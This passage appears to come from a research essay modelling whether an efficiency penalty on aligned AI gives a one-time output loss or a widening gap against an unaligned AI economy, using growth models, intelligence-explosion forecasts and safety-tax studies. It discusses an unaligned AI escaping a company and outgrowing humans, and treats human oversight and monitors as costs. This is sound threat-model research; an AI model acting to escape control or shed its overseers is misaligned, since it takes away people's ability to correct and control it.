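An efficiency penalty would still lower the aligned side's output without slowing its growth in this economy. Falling computer prices drive the growth, and if both sides can buy computers at those prices, both grow by 45%. But the lasting loss is larger when machines replace human workers, because investment then increases labour as well as equipment. A 10% penalty leaves the aligned side with 63% of its rival's output, compared with 80% with human workers. If jobs worth 5% of output stay with humans, growth falls to about 31% and the aligned side produces 69% of its rival's output.

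The result depends on what makes computers cheaper. In a variant of the model where technology improves with production experience, steady growth becomes impossible if machines take over human jobs worth just one percentage point of output, and growth speeds up without limit.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also expect growth to follow computing power. They suggest that full automation could raise economic growth towards 20% to 30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's Law (the regular improvement in computer chips). This could fit either growth model. If computing power grows mainly because chips get cheaper for everyone, a penalty lowers the aligned side's output once. If it grows mainly because owners reinvest what their chips earn, the aligned side earns less and buys fewer chips, so the penalty compounds.

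### How much work do machines have to take over?

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, found that an economy can behave like the AK model before machines can do every task. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task humans can.) They divide work into many small tasks, all necessary. People can do every task, while machines can do a fraction b of them, and in those tasks one unit of capital replaces one worker.

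The economy is in its AK phase when

K/L ≤ b/(1 − b)

If machines can do 90% of tasks, returns to capital don't diminish until there are nine units of capital per worker. Below that limit, there are too few machines to do all the tasks they could, so people do some of them too. An extra machine is then as useful as an extra worker, and output is A(K + L). Above the limit, machines do all the tasks they can, people do the rest, and labour is scarce again. The limit is the same however poorly one task substitutes for another.

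The economy stays in the AK phase only if machines keep taking over new tasks as capital accumulates. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a burst of automation makes labour abundant, but many difficult tasks remain unautomated, and labour becomes scarce again after about nine years. A penalty would compound during those years and then largely stop compounding.

For long-run growth, the important number is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Call it x. When x is low, the economy grows at

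g = x/(1 − ε)

where ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5, so taking over 1% of the remaining tasks each year gives growth of 2%. This formula contains neither A nor τ, so a penalty lowers only the level of output.

When x is above 9%, automation no longer limits growth, which then depends on how fast capital accumulates. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, growth is 18% a year, and a 10% penalty permanently reduces it to 15.5%. In this model, the same penalty therefore lowers only the level of output if automation is slow, but lowers the growth rate if automation is fast.

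In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimated x, the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, for the United States. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They found a rate of 1.7% a year for American businesses since 1950, and 4.2% a year for the computer industry between 1987 and 2017. Both rates are well below the 9% threshold for compounding, so the penalty would be a one-time loss if automation continued at its past pace. However, the measurements are rough, and AI could make automation much faster.

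### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti think growth will speed up slowly even if automation continues. They call hard-to-automate tasks "weak links", because an economy that needs every task can produce no more than its scarcest task allows. Aghion and Jones had earlier reached a similar conclusion from "cost disease", the economist William Baumol's idea that the activities hardest to improve increasingly hold back the rest.

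Suppose AI became infinitely productive at everything software now does, which accounts for about 2% of American output. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, total output would rise by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of output, the total would rise by less than a fifth. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of all tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise about 3.6-fold. After that, output could grow only as fast as people got better at the remaining tasks, such as wiring an old building or looking after a kindergarten class.

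Computers' share of income is one piece of evidence for a low elasticity of substitution. Their share of income in American business fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share should have risen as they became cheaper.

Permanent weak links would make a penalty on AI almost harmless. The direct loss of output is roughly the penalty multiplied by capital's share of income. Jones and Tonetti put that share at 42% in 2023, so a 10% penalty on machines alone would at first lower output by about 4%. In their scenario with permanent weak links, capital's share eventually falls to zero. Both sides would then have more machine work than they could use, and their output would depend on their people.

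Korinek and Suh's condition is the best reply to the weak-links argument. Difficult tasks hold an economy back only while labour is scarce. If automation outpaces capital accumulation, labour stops being scarce, even though the tasks still complement one another. New kinds of work might not save the weak-links argument either. Trammell and Korinek argue that human abilities are finite, so machines that matched all of them could also do any job people invented later.

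Jones and Tonetti accept that complete automation would lead to explosive growth. They simulate three paths, in which machines eventually do every task, never do some tasks, or approach full automation without reaching it. If automation continues at the pace seen across American business, economic growth is only 2.5% in 2075, and the three paths look the same for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

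The dispute is therefore mostly about when machines will take over the last weak links. Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), says that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them. Bayesian Investor, in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects that to happen much sooner and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The historical estimates cannot settle the matter, partly because they depend heavily on the assumed pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, but that minimum falls to 0.1 points if the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported.

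Some forecasts for the near future are lower still. Jones and Tonetti report that Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points. Over ten years, the two estimates add up to about 1% and 7%. Either would leave the economy close to the ones in the historical data, where a 10% penalty eventually lowers output by 20% to 30%. But a one-decade forecast is little guide to what happens after full automation. Trammell and Korinek add that such studies tend to cover the automation of production but not of research.

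### Work that only the aligned side leaves to people

A society might keep some tasks for people even if machines could do them. Korinek and Suh mention judges and priests, and Trammell and Korinek's examples include human oversight of the values that AI systems pursue. If both sides kept the same tasks for people, those tasks would limit output for both. But an unaligned AI would have no reason to keep human overseers.

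Suppose the unaligned economy is AK and grows by 10% a year, as in the earlier example. The aligned economy starts out equally productive, but human oversight has an exponent of 0.05 in its production and the number of overseers is fixed. Its growth rate falls as its capital outgrows its overseers:

| Growth in the aligned side's capital so far | Aligned growth rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
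| None | 10.0% | 0.0 |
| 10-fold | 8.4% | 1.6 |
| 100-fold | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 5.6% | 4.4 |

After about 25 years, when its capital has grown tenfold, the aligned side is growing more slowly than it would with a constant 10% penalty. An efficiency test at the start would show no penalty, because oversight would not reduce output at first. To avoid the slowdown, the aligned side would have to let each overseer supervise more and more machines without losing control of them.

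### If only land stays fixed

Even an economy without workers would need land, energy and minerals. Growiec and Prettner list further physical limits, including the electric grid, cooling and how small chips can get. Korinek and Suh distinguish inputs that investment can increase from those it can't. Chips and the factories that make them may be scarce for years, but people can build more of both, whereas investment can't create more of the minerals that go into them.

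Most replies argue that these limits are far away. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5% of income and that this share is not rising appreciably. Sunlight delivers more than 5,000 times as much energy to the Earth's surface as humanity uses. Rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust, so people could keep extracting them with enough energy.

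Fast growth would use up this slack within decades. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about 284 years to match all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface, but at 20% a year it would take 43.

Suppose, then, that machines do all the work and only land, meaning all natural resources, stays fixed. If 5% of income goes to land and each side has its own land, the model is mathematically the same as the earlier Solow economy, with an exponent of 0.95 on capital. A 10% penalty lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Even so, the aligned side eventually produces only 0.9^(1/0.05), or about 12%, of its rival's output.

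The loss builds up slowly. If depreciation is 5% and growth is 3%, the earlier formula gives a convergence speed of 0.4% a year, so half of the adjustment takes about 173 years.

AI hardware becomes obsolete much faster than buildings or roads. With depreciation at 30% and growth still at 3%, half of the adjustment takes 42 years. Growth would probably also exceed 3%. Trammell and Korinek calculate that raising the capital share from 33% to 95% multiplies long-run growth more than tenfold for the same technological progress. If technology raised productivity by 1% a year, output would grow by 20% a year instead of 1.5%. With 30% depreciation and 20% growth, half of the adjustment would take 28 years.

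The table shows the aligned side's output as a percentage of the unaligned side's after a 10% penalty begins. The AK economies start with the same depreciation and growth.

| Depreciation + growth | Half of adjustment | Land economy, 25 years | AK economy, 25 years | Land economy, 100 years | AK economy, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% + 3% | 173 years | 75% | 74% | 48% | 40% |
| 30% + 3% | 42 years | 47% | 39% | 18% | 3% |
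| 30% + 20% | 28 years | 36% | 26% | 14% | under 1% |

Fast depreciation makes the loss occur sooner in both economies. An economy whose hardware wears out quickly must reinvest more to keep growing at a given rate, so a penalty that reduces investment does more damage each year. Fast depreciation also makes the two models differ sooner, because the land economy gets closer to its floor of 12%.

Over several decades, such an economy would be hard to distinguish from an AK economy. In the first row, the aligned side's capital initially grows 0.8 percentage points more slowly than its rival's. This gap would stay constant in an AK economy, while in the land economy it narrows only to 0.67 points after 50 years, a change that ordinary swings in growth would hide. In the faster cases, the aligned side loses more than half of its relative output within 25 years under either model. The floor affects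 whether the aligned side survives as a small part of the world economy, but it does little to help that side keep a large share.

Land's share may not stay at 5%. Korinek and Suh use 10% in one illustration, which would raise the floor from 12% to 35%. A 50% share would raise it to 81%. Trammell and Korinek also consider a resource that machines cannot replace and technology does not make more productive. As machines multiply, that resource's share of income rises towards one and growth stops. If the aligned side had kept its own resources, its output would then recover most of its loss relative to its rival's, ending at 90% of the rival's level. They note that energy is hard to replace in the short run but easier to replace over longer periods. Resources may have stayed cheap only because people kept finding ways to use them more efficiently, in which case the 5% share depends on continued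 progress.

### What the data show

In 2021 the American economist William Nordhaus tested whether information technology was about to cause explosive growth. According to Trammell and Korinek's summary, he found that capital and labour still complemented each other, growth was not rising, and information technology was not taking over the capital stock. Capital's share of income had risen only modestly, and other forces could easily explain the rise. An unpublished update to 2025 by one of the two reached the same conclusions.

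A more direct test is whether machines are starting to reproduce themselves. Trammell has discussed the problem of measuring this in an interview with Forethought. If robots and computers could make more robots and computers, as in Rebelo's "core" of capital goods, producing them would take little human labour, even counting the work of suppliers and their suppliers. The unpublished update also examined the supply chains for robotics and computer equipment, and found little evidence that machines could yet drive explosive growth this way.

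An economy near its AK phase should show both a falling labour share and much faster growth, but the evidence for these is mixed. In the data that Jones and Tonetti use, labour's share of income in American business fell from 67% in 2000 to 58% in 2023. However, a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which Trammell and Korinek cite, found that AI language models had so far brought only modest productivity gains.

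AI chips are multiplying at a rate an AK model might predict. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, or grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures that Trammell and Korinek cite. But a single industry can expand this fast by drawing money, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy. Trammell and Korinek put American spending on information-processing equipment at about $0.5 trillion in 2024, in a $29 trillion economy. If that spending doubled every year and the economy grew normally, it would exceed total output in about six years. Chips can keep multiplying for longer only if they get cheaper or if what they produce pays for more of them.

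Shortages of memory chips or electricity would be weak evidence for the Solow model. They would show that returns diminish when one part of the system grows faster than the rest, but returns might not keep diminishing, because companies can build more memory factories and power lines. Prices that stayed high after years of heavy investment would be stronger evidence.

### Which observations would separate the models?

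| What to measure | Expected if the penalty lowers output once | Expected if the penalty compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour used to make robots, chips and power plants, including suppliers | Stays substantial | Falls towards zero |
| Return on new capital as the stock grows | Keeps falling | Levels off well above depreciation |
| Computers' share of income as computing gets cheaper | Falls, as it has since 2000 | Rises |
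| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Stays near 2% to 4% | Rises above about 9% |
| Natural resources' share of income | Rises as machines multiply | Stays very low |
| Effect of a lasting rise in investment | Growth speeds up, then slows again | Growth stays higher |

The amount of labour used to make capital goods is probably the best early sign that diminishing returns to capital are disappearing, because labour's share of total income can be misleading. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which machines reproduce without human help while consumer goods still need workers. If capital and labour combine in consumer goods as they do in the Solow model, labour's share stays constant even as the capital stock explodes. A penalty on making machines would then compound every year, but labour's share would not reveal it. Trammell and Korinek also warn that if automated research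 triggers the change, there may be very little warning in ordinary economic data.

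## Does automated research turn a fixed penalty into a widening gap?

The models so far have taken technological progress as given. But progress comes from research, and aligning AI could make research less efficient too, for example if an aligned system had to check every experiment before running it. In an earlier Solow example, technology improved by 2% a year on the unaligned side and 1.5% on the aligned side, so the aligned side fell further behind every year. A constant penalty on research can cause a lasting difference in growth rates like this, but only if new ideas do not get harder to find, or if better technology speeds up research enough to offset the added difficulty.

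Growth economists often describe technological progress with an equation like this:

g_A = θ · A^(−β) · L^λ

Here g_A is the growth rate of technology, A is its level, and L is the number of researchers. θ, which measured the work of a robot in the previous section, is now the efficiency of research, so a 10% research penalty multiplies θ by 0.9. The exponent λ shows how much adding researchers helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, progress less than doubles, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

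The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 3 and λ is 1, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to an eighth, unless the number of researchers also rises eightfold.

### When ideas get harder to find

Charles Jones's 1995 model of research assumes that β is above zero. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because growth comes from research but lasts only if the number of researchers keeps increasing. If that number grows at rate n, technology eventually grows at λn/β. This formula doesn't contain θ, so a research penalty lowers the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate.

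At first, a 10% penalty slows the aligned side's progress by a tenth. As that side falls behind, it works on easier problems than its rival, which partly offsets its lower efficiency. If β is 3, the two effects cancel once its technology is 0.9^(1/3), or about 0.965, times as advanced as its rival's, and both sides then progress at the same rate. Half of this gap opens in ln 2/(λn) years, which is about 69 years if λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year.

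In Paul Romer's 1990 model, β is zero, so each discovery makes the next one easier by just enough to keep growth constant with a fixed number of researchers. The growth rate is θL^λ, and a 10% penalty permanently reduces it by a tenth, for example from 2% to 1.8%.

The table shows the aligned side's technology as a percentage of its rival's for several values of β. Technology grows by 2% a year before the penalty in each case.

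| β | After 100 years | After 300 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 72% | 66% |
| 0 | 82% | 55% | 0% |

The historical record is evidence against a β of zero. The number of researchers has grown greatly over the past century, which Romer's equation implies should have sped up technological progress, but the pace of progress in the leading economies has stayed roughly constant. Trammell and Korinek note that a β of zero could still fit this record if λ were also close to zero, so that extra researchers hardly helped.

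If Jones is right, a constant research penalty can't keep the aligned side's progress at 1.5% a year while its rival continues at 2%, but slower growth in its number of researchers could. With β at 3 and λ at 1, those rates would follow if the aligned side's research workforce grew by 4.5% a year and its rival's by 6%. This might happen if every aligned AI researcher needed a human supervisor and there were too few people to hire.

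### When machines do the research

Automated research creates a feedback loop. Better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Trammell and Korinek first consider an economy in which production still needs people, so capital and output grow in proportion to technology. Replacing L with capital in the research equation, and holding the population constant, gives

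g_A ∝ θ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is below β, progress slows as technology advances, and the penalty has a level effect. With λ at 1 and β at 3, the aligned side's technology ends up at 0.949 times its rival's (0.9^(1/2)). The loss is larger than with human researchers (0.965) because an economy with worse technology can also build fewer research machines.

If λ equals β, technology grows at a constant rate, and a 10% penalty lowers that rate by a tenth. If λ is above β, growth is hyperbolic, meaning it keeps speeding up and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. A 10% penalty then makes the time to that date 11% longer, and the aligned side's relative position falls towards zero, as with Solow's slightly increasing returns.

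Capital can also contribute to production, which strengthens the loop. Trammell and Korinek show that growth is then hyperbolic if

λ/(1 − α) > β

The factor 1/(1 − α) is the same multiplier that enlarged the penalty in the Solow model. With α at 1/3 and λ at 1, the left side is 1.5. If β is 3, this is too low for hyperbolic growth, and a 10% research penalty eventually lowers output by 10%.

The condition is much easier to meet once machines also do most of the production. In the earlier example, where only land is fixed, the exponent on capital was 0.95, and a penalty on production left the aligned side with at least 12% of its rival's output. That calculation took technological progress as given. If machines also did the research, the left side of the condition would be 20, far above 3. Growth would be hyperbolic, and the 12% floor would disappear, at least until natural resources held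 back production more strongly.

A penalty on production can also do increasing damage when both sides have the same technology. In the AK model, the gap between their growth rates is sτA, so it widens if research raises A, even though τ stays constant. With the earlier values (A = 0.5, s = 0.3, τ = 0.1), the gap starts at 1.5 percentage points. If A grows by 2% a year, the gap doubles in 35 years. If the two sides started with equal capital, the aligned side would have 0.8% as much as its rival after a century, compared with 22% if A had stayed the same. Humans who began with 99% of all capital would lose their majority after 98 years instead of 306.

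### A small lead under hyperbolic growth

Under hyperbolic growth, a side can fall behind without any continuing penalty. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world uses the formula

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, and k is a constant. In this formula, the growth rate is k times output, so a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one.

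Suppose the unaligned side starts with an output of 1 and k is 0.05, so under the formula its output reaches infinity after 20 years. The aligned side starts with 10% less output and is otherwise just as efficient.

| Year | Unaligned output | Unaligned growth rate | Aligned output | Aligned growth rate | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5% | 0.9 | 4.5% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.6 | 8.2% | 0.82 |
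| 15 | 4.0 | 20% | 2.8 | 14% | 0.69 |
| 19 | 20 | 100% | 6.2 | 31% | 0.31 |
| 19.8 | 100 | 500% | 8.3 | 41% | 0.08 |

Most of the relative loss comes in the last few years. An observer in year 10 would see that the gap had grown from 10% to 18%, which might not seem alarming. No real economy can reach infinite output, so the last rows matter only if growth gets that fast before something stops it. Davidson thinks one country could dominate in this way only if output eventually doubled every couple of years, and he finds it plausible that output could double within weeks at the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect human-level AI to speed up growth significantly.

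A one-time loss of capital, which stays the same in proportion in the AK model, therefore widens under hyperbolic growth.

### What a delay costs

A penalty may be a delay, which leaves a constant percentage gap when growth is exponential. The next table compares exponential growth with two other growth laws. In each case, the leading side initially grows by 5% a year and the aligned side follows the same path one year later. The slowing case assumes that output is proportional to technology, the number of researchers is fixed, and β is 3.

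| Year | Slowing growth | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| 19 | 99% | 95% | 50% |
| 19.8 | 99% | 95% | 17% |

The 10% lower start in Davidson's formula is equivalent to a delay of 2.2 years. The importance of a delay depends on its length relative to the time the leading economy takes to double. A one-year delay matters more when output doubles every few months than when it doubles every 14 years.

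Delays that affect everyone are less serious. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) concludes that a lag of a few years between increased AI research and the resulting technology would postpone, but not prevent, a century's worth of progress in a decade. If both sides face the same lag, neither gains on the other.

### Trade, copying and alliances

Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that countries trade. Countries that trade extensively form a single economy, so the larger trading bloc grows faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if all other countries traded with each other, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

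This changes the strategy-stealing argument. Under hyperbolic growth, having 98 allies makes each of the 99 human groups grow faster if they trade and share their research, whereas allies made no difference to their growth when growth rates were constant. If a 10% penalty reduces k to 0.9k for an alliance of humans with aligned AI, the alliance still outgrows a separate unaligned economy as long as it starts with more than 53% of total output. It wins easily if it starts with 99%. But if the 99 human groups refused to cooperate, each would start level with the AI and lose.

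Trade between the aligned and unaligned sides would also reduce the penalty's effect. Suppose they share one market, capital is the only input, and both reinvest everything they earn. Ignoring depreciation, a 10% penalty means the aligned side's return is always a tenth lower. By the time the unaligned side's capital has grown 100-fold, the aligned side's has grown 63-fold. In two separate hyperbolic economies with the same penalty and equal starts, the aligned side would have about 9% as much output as the unaligned side at that point. With trade, the aligned side's share still falls towards zero if growth continues, but much more slowly.

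Davidson is most convinced by the objection that a leader has to discover new technology, while others can buy, steal or reverse-engineer it. He gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. Under hyperbolic growth, however, copying would protect the aligned side only if the copying got faster as growth sped up. If that side copied everything a year late, it would have half its rival's output in year 19 of the example above.

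Alliances may also break up. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or a strong government could hold a bloc together. A common interest in keeping control might do the same for humans facing an unaligned AI.

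He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He thinks a single company is less likely to be able to do this. In his example, a company with $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before rivals caught up would have to double that capital every month to overtake the $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. An unaligned AI that escaped from one company might start from a similar position, but without the company's legal right to own factories.

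### How strong is the feedback?

Whether growth becomes hyperbolic depends mainly on the ratio λ/β. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors (2020) estimated it at about 1/3 for the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek conclude that, at that ratio, automating research alone would not sustain even exponential growth if the population were constant. If the population were growing, it would raise long-run growth in technology from a third of the population growth rate to a half. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the estimate is too low, because researchers' average ability fell as a larger share of people became researchers. Correcting for this raises the ratio to about 3/5, which is still below one. The correction matters for AI because developers could add researchers without any fall in average ability, by copying their best one.

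Bloom and his co-authors could estimate the ratio between λ and β but not their separate values, which leaves the size of a one-time loss uncertain. If λ is 1 and β is 3, a 10% cut in θ eventually lowers technology by 3.5% when people do the research. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the ratio is the same but the loss is 30%, though it takes centuries to build up. If the penalty instead acts like having 10% fewer researchers, the loss depends only on the ratio and is 3.5% in both cases.

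The ratio appears to be much higher in the industries that produce AI. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the number of people working to improve them, so λ/β would be about 5 if chipmakers had no help from discoveries elsewhere. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) found that the computing needed for many AI capabilities had roughly halved each year. The number of AI researchers grew more slowly than this efficiency, which implies a ratio above one for software.

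Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses this evidence to make a forecast. The forecast depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and computing power stays constant, progress speeds up when r is above one and slows down when it is below one. The paper starts with an r of about 1.4, from computer vision, and raises it to 4, mainly because more efficient training also makes AI more capable. It then lowers the estimate to 1.2 because computing power would no longer be growing and further improvements would get harder to find. Its range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives about a 60% chance that progress would speed up at first.

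In this model, any harm from a research penalty would begin within months. Fully automated research initially makes software progress eight times as fast, so software doubles in about 11 days instead of three months. If r stayed at 1.2, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before, and the formula would give an infinite software level after 11 months. A developer whose research was 10% slower would get there about five weeks later. But Forethought expects r to fall as software approaches a limit. Both developers would eventually reach the same limit, which would close the software gap. The slower one would suffer lasting harm only if its rival had used the lead to gain something permanent, such as land or energy.

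### Scarce computing power

AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and better software alone does not provide more computers. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill show how much this matters in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Their central estimates of r were above one in all three fields, but the ranges extended below one.

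The paper also estimates r from OpenAI's own spending and staff numbers. From late 2022, OpenAI's computing grew at 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, measured in natural logarithms, while software efficiency grew at 1.1. Computing accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so research effort grew at about 1.15 and r comes to just under one. These estimates assume that computing and researchers increase together. If only the number of AI researchers increases, the paper multiplies each estimate by the remaining third of spending, which puts all of them below one.

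The correction depends heavily on how much computing matters. In interviews for the *AI 2027* scenario, AI researchers expected to progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing. That corresponds to an exponent on computing of about 0.2, which would reduce estimates of r by only about a fifth. Ho and Whitfill's figure of two thirds comes from spending shares, which match exponents only in competitive markets.

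*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure directly how well AI labour can replace computing, but its two models gave contradictory answers. In the main model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, so more AI researchers could make up for scarce computing. The alternative model accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier of AI. Its elasticity of substitution is close to zero, so extra researchers would be of little use without more computing.

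A penalty would also have different effects in these two models. If computing power is the bottleneck, aligned AI could be 10% worse at thinking up experiments while barely slowing research, because there would be more ideas than computing power to test them. But if safety tests used a tenth of the computing power available for experiments, research would slow by a tenth.

In some of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, adding researchers can raise the rate of progress only up to a ceiling, perhaps because each experiment must wait for the result of the last. A penalty that acts like having fewer researchers therefore fades as both sides approach the same ceiling. But a safety check that lengthens every step by 10% lowers the ceiling, and with it the growth rate, by 9%. If β is zero, as these models assume, that loss compounds for as long as research continues.

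*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists data and human labour as possible bottlenecks alongside computing, and any of the three could weaken the effect of better AI on research. Trammell and Korinek suggest that AI may need to learn from what people do at work, so the supply of useful data might grow only as fast as the economy. In that case, even a million brilliant AI researchers would eventually run short of new information.

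### Research tasks that people keep

A constant penalty changes θ, but whether growth is hyperbolic depends on the exponents. An ordinary efficiency loss can therefore delay hyperbolic growth on the aligned side but can't prevent it. A rule about who does the research could prevent it.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides AI research into tasks that complement one another. Better technology gets more research out of each unit of computing and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks are complements, cheaper AI labour helps less and less while people still have to do some of them. The model leaves out a possible shortage of computing for experiments.

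Suppose an aligned developer always has people review a fixed share of research decisions, while its rival automates everything. The aligned developer's progress would eventually depend on how many reviewers it could find, as in Jones's model, but its rival's progress could become hyperbolic. No constant τ describes such a gap. As with human oversight in production, the reviews might slow research very little at first.

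Feedback can also be strong across the economy even when it is weak in each industry. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which discoveries in one sector help research in others and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh how much harder new ideas become to find. In the paper's simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough.

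Growth could therefore still become hyperbolic with an r below one for software, once other research was partly automated. The date depends on a simple simulation of trends in AI progress and is much less certain than the claim that feedback effects in different sectors add together.

### Would faster progress show a feedback loop?

In their 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek wrote that AI was starting to contribute to research. They cited an analysis by the evaluator METR, which found that the length of the longest tasks AI systems could handle had been doubling about every seven months.

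Companies were also using more computing power, so that trend alone does not show that AI was improving itself. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might have sped up improvements in software, but they think the evidence on the pace of software progress is weak.

Even a clear speed-up could be a one-time gain. If AI tools double researchers' productivity and then raise it no further, the rate of progress doubles at once, then slows as ideas get harder to find. In a feedback loop with r above one, progress would keep accelerating.

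In Forethought's model, the difference might appear within a year. Suppose AI takes over all the research and at first cuts software's doubling time from 3 months to 1.5, while computing power stays constant. If r is 0.6, the next five doublings take ten months, and by then progress has slowed to its original pace. If r is 1.2, they take seven months, and the doubling after that takes less than six weeks.

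Real companies keep buying computers, which could hide a slowdown. They also automate research gradually, so progress could speed up several times as AI takes over more tasks and still slow down once no tasks are left to automate. Comparing the pace of progress in two periods could therefore show that AI research had become faster, but not that r was above one.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group improves its software. They would also test whether improvements found in small training runs work in large ones. If the improvements do carry over, scarce computing power would be less of an obstacle to the feedback loop. Testing this at the frontier requires enough computing power to train a frontier model, so only a few companies could do it.

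## What does alignment cost in practice, and which part of growth does it slow?

The earlier examples mostly applied a 10% penalty to output, but real alignment penalties take several forms. Running a second model to monitor the first reduces output per chip. Paying for safety work instead of new data centres reduces saving. Giving up a promising line of research slows technological progress, and holding back a model causes delay.

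The table shows the effect of each cost when only the aligned side bears it. A widening gap means the difference in growth rates keeps increasing.

| Alignment cost | Solow model | AK model | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing per task (output) | Level effect | Growth effect | Widening gap |
| A fixed share of output spent on safety (saving) | Level effect | Growth effect | Widening gap |
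| Research less efficient by a constant proportion (technology) | Level effect if ideas get harder to find, otherwise growth effect | Growth effect or widening gap | Widening gap |
| A single delay (timing) | Level effect | Level effect | Widening gap |

The research penalty does more harm in the AK model because technology there determines how fast machines can build other machines. With the earlier values, technology that is 3.5% less advanced lowers growth from 10% to about 9.5%, even if the gap never widens.

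### What safety training does to performance

An early study by Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found in 2021 that simple alignment methods, such as a carefully written prompt, did not make large models perform worse. In 2022 the company reported that alignment training improved scores on almost all of its language tests.

Results for reasoning models were less encouraging. *Safety Tax* (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a fairly small reasoning model, to refuse harmful requests using two sets of examples. Training on SafeChain, whose examples reason about the request before answering, reduced average reasoning accuracy by 7.09%. Training on DirectRefusal, whose examples refuse with hardly any reasoning, made the model safer than SafeChain did but reduced accuracy by 30.91%. Two other reasoning models also lost about 15 points on a graduate-level science test after training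 on DirectRefusal.

Much of that loss seems to come from the training data. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes it mainly to safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own. Rewriting the examples in DirectRefusal to match the model's style gave 30.2% better average reasoning accuracy than ordinary training on the originals. Ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively.

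Other researchers try to prevent the loss during training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) restricts each training step to changes that should roughly preserve general performance. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) rewards the model for answers that a program can check and trains it on problems of moderate difficulty. The paper counts the tax as zero if reasoning performance does not fall.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests an earlier intervention, which adds artificial texts to the data from which a model first learns language. This had a marginal effect on general capabilities and needed no new algorithm. The paper also counts complexity as part of the alignment tax, since developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique that fits into their existing process.

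*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that studies of the alignment tax measure different things and do not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. It also discusses evidence that safety training may change a model's refusals more readily than its knowledge or reasoning, which could explain why teaching a model to refuse does so little harm to its other abilities. But refusing harmful requests is only a small part of doing what its principals want, and an AI that runs a factory or a research programme may need training that harms those abilities much more.

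### From a test score to τ

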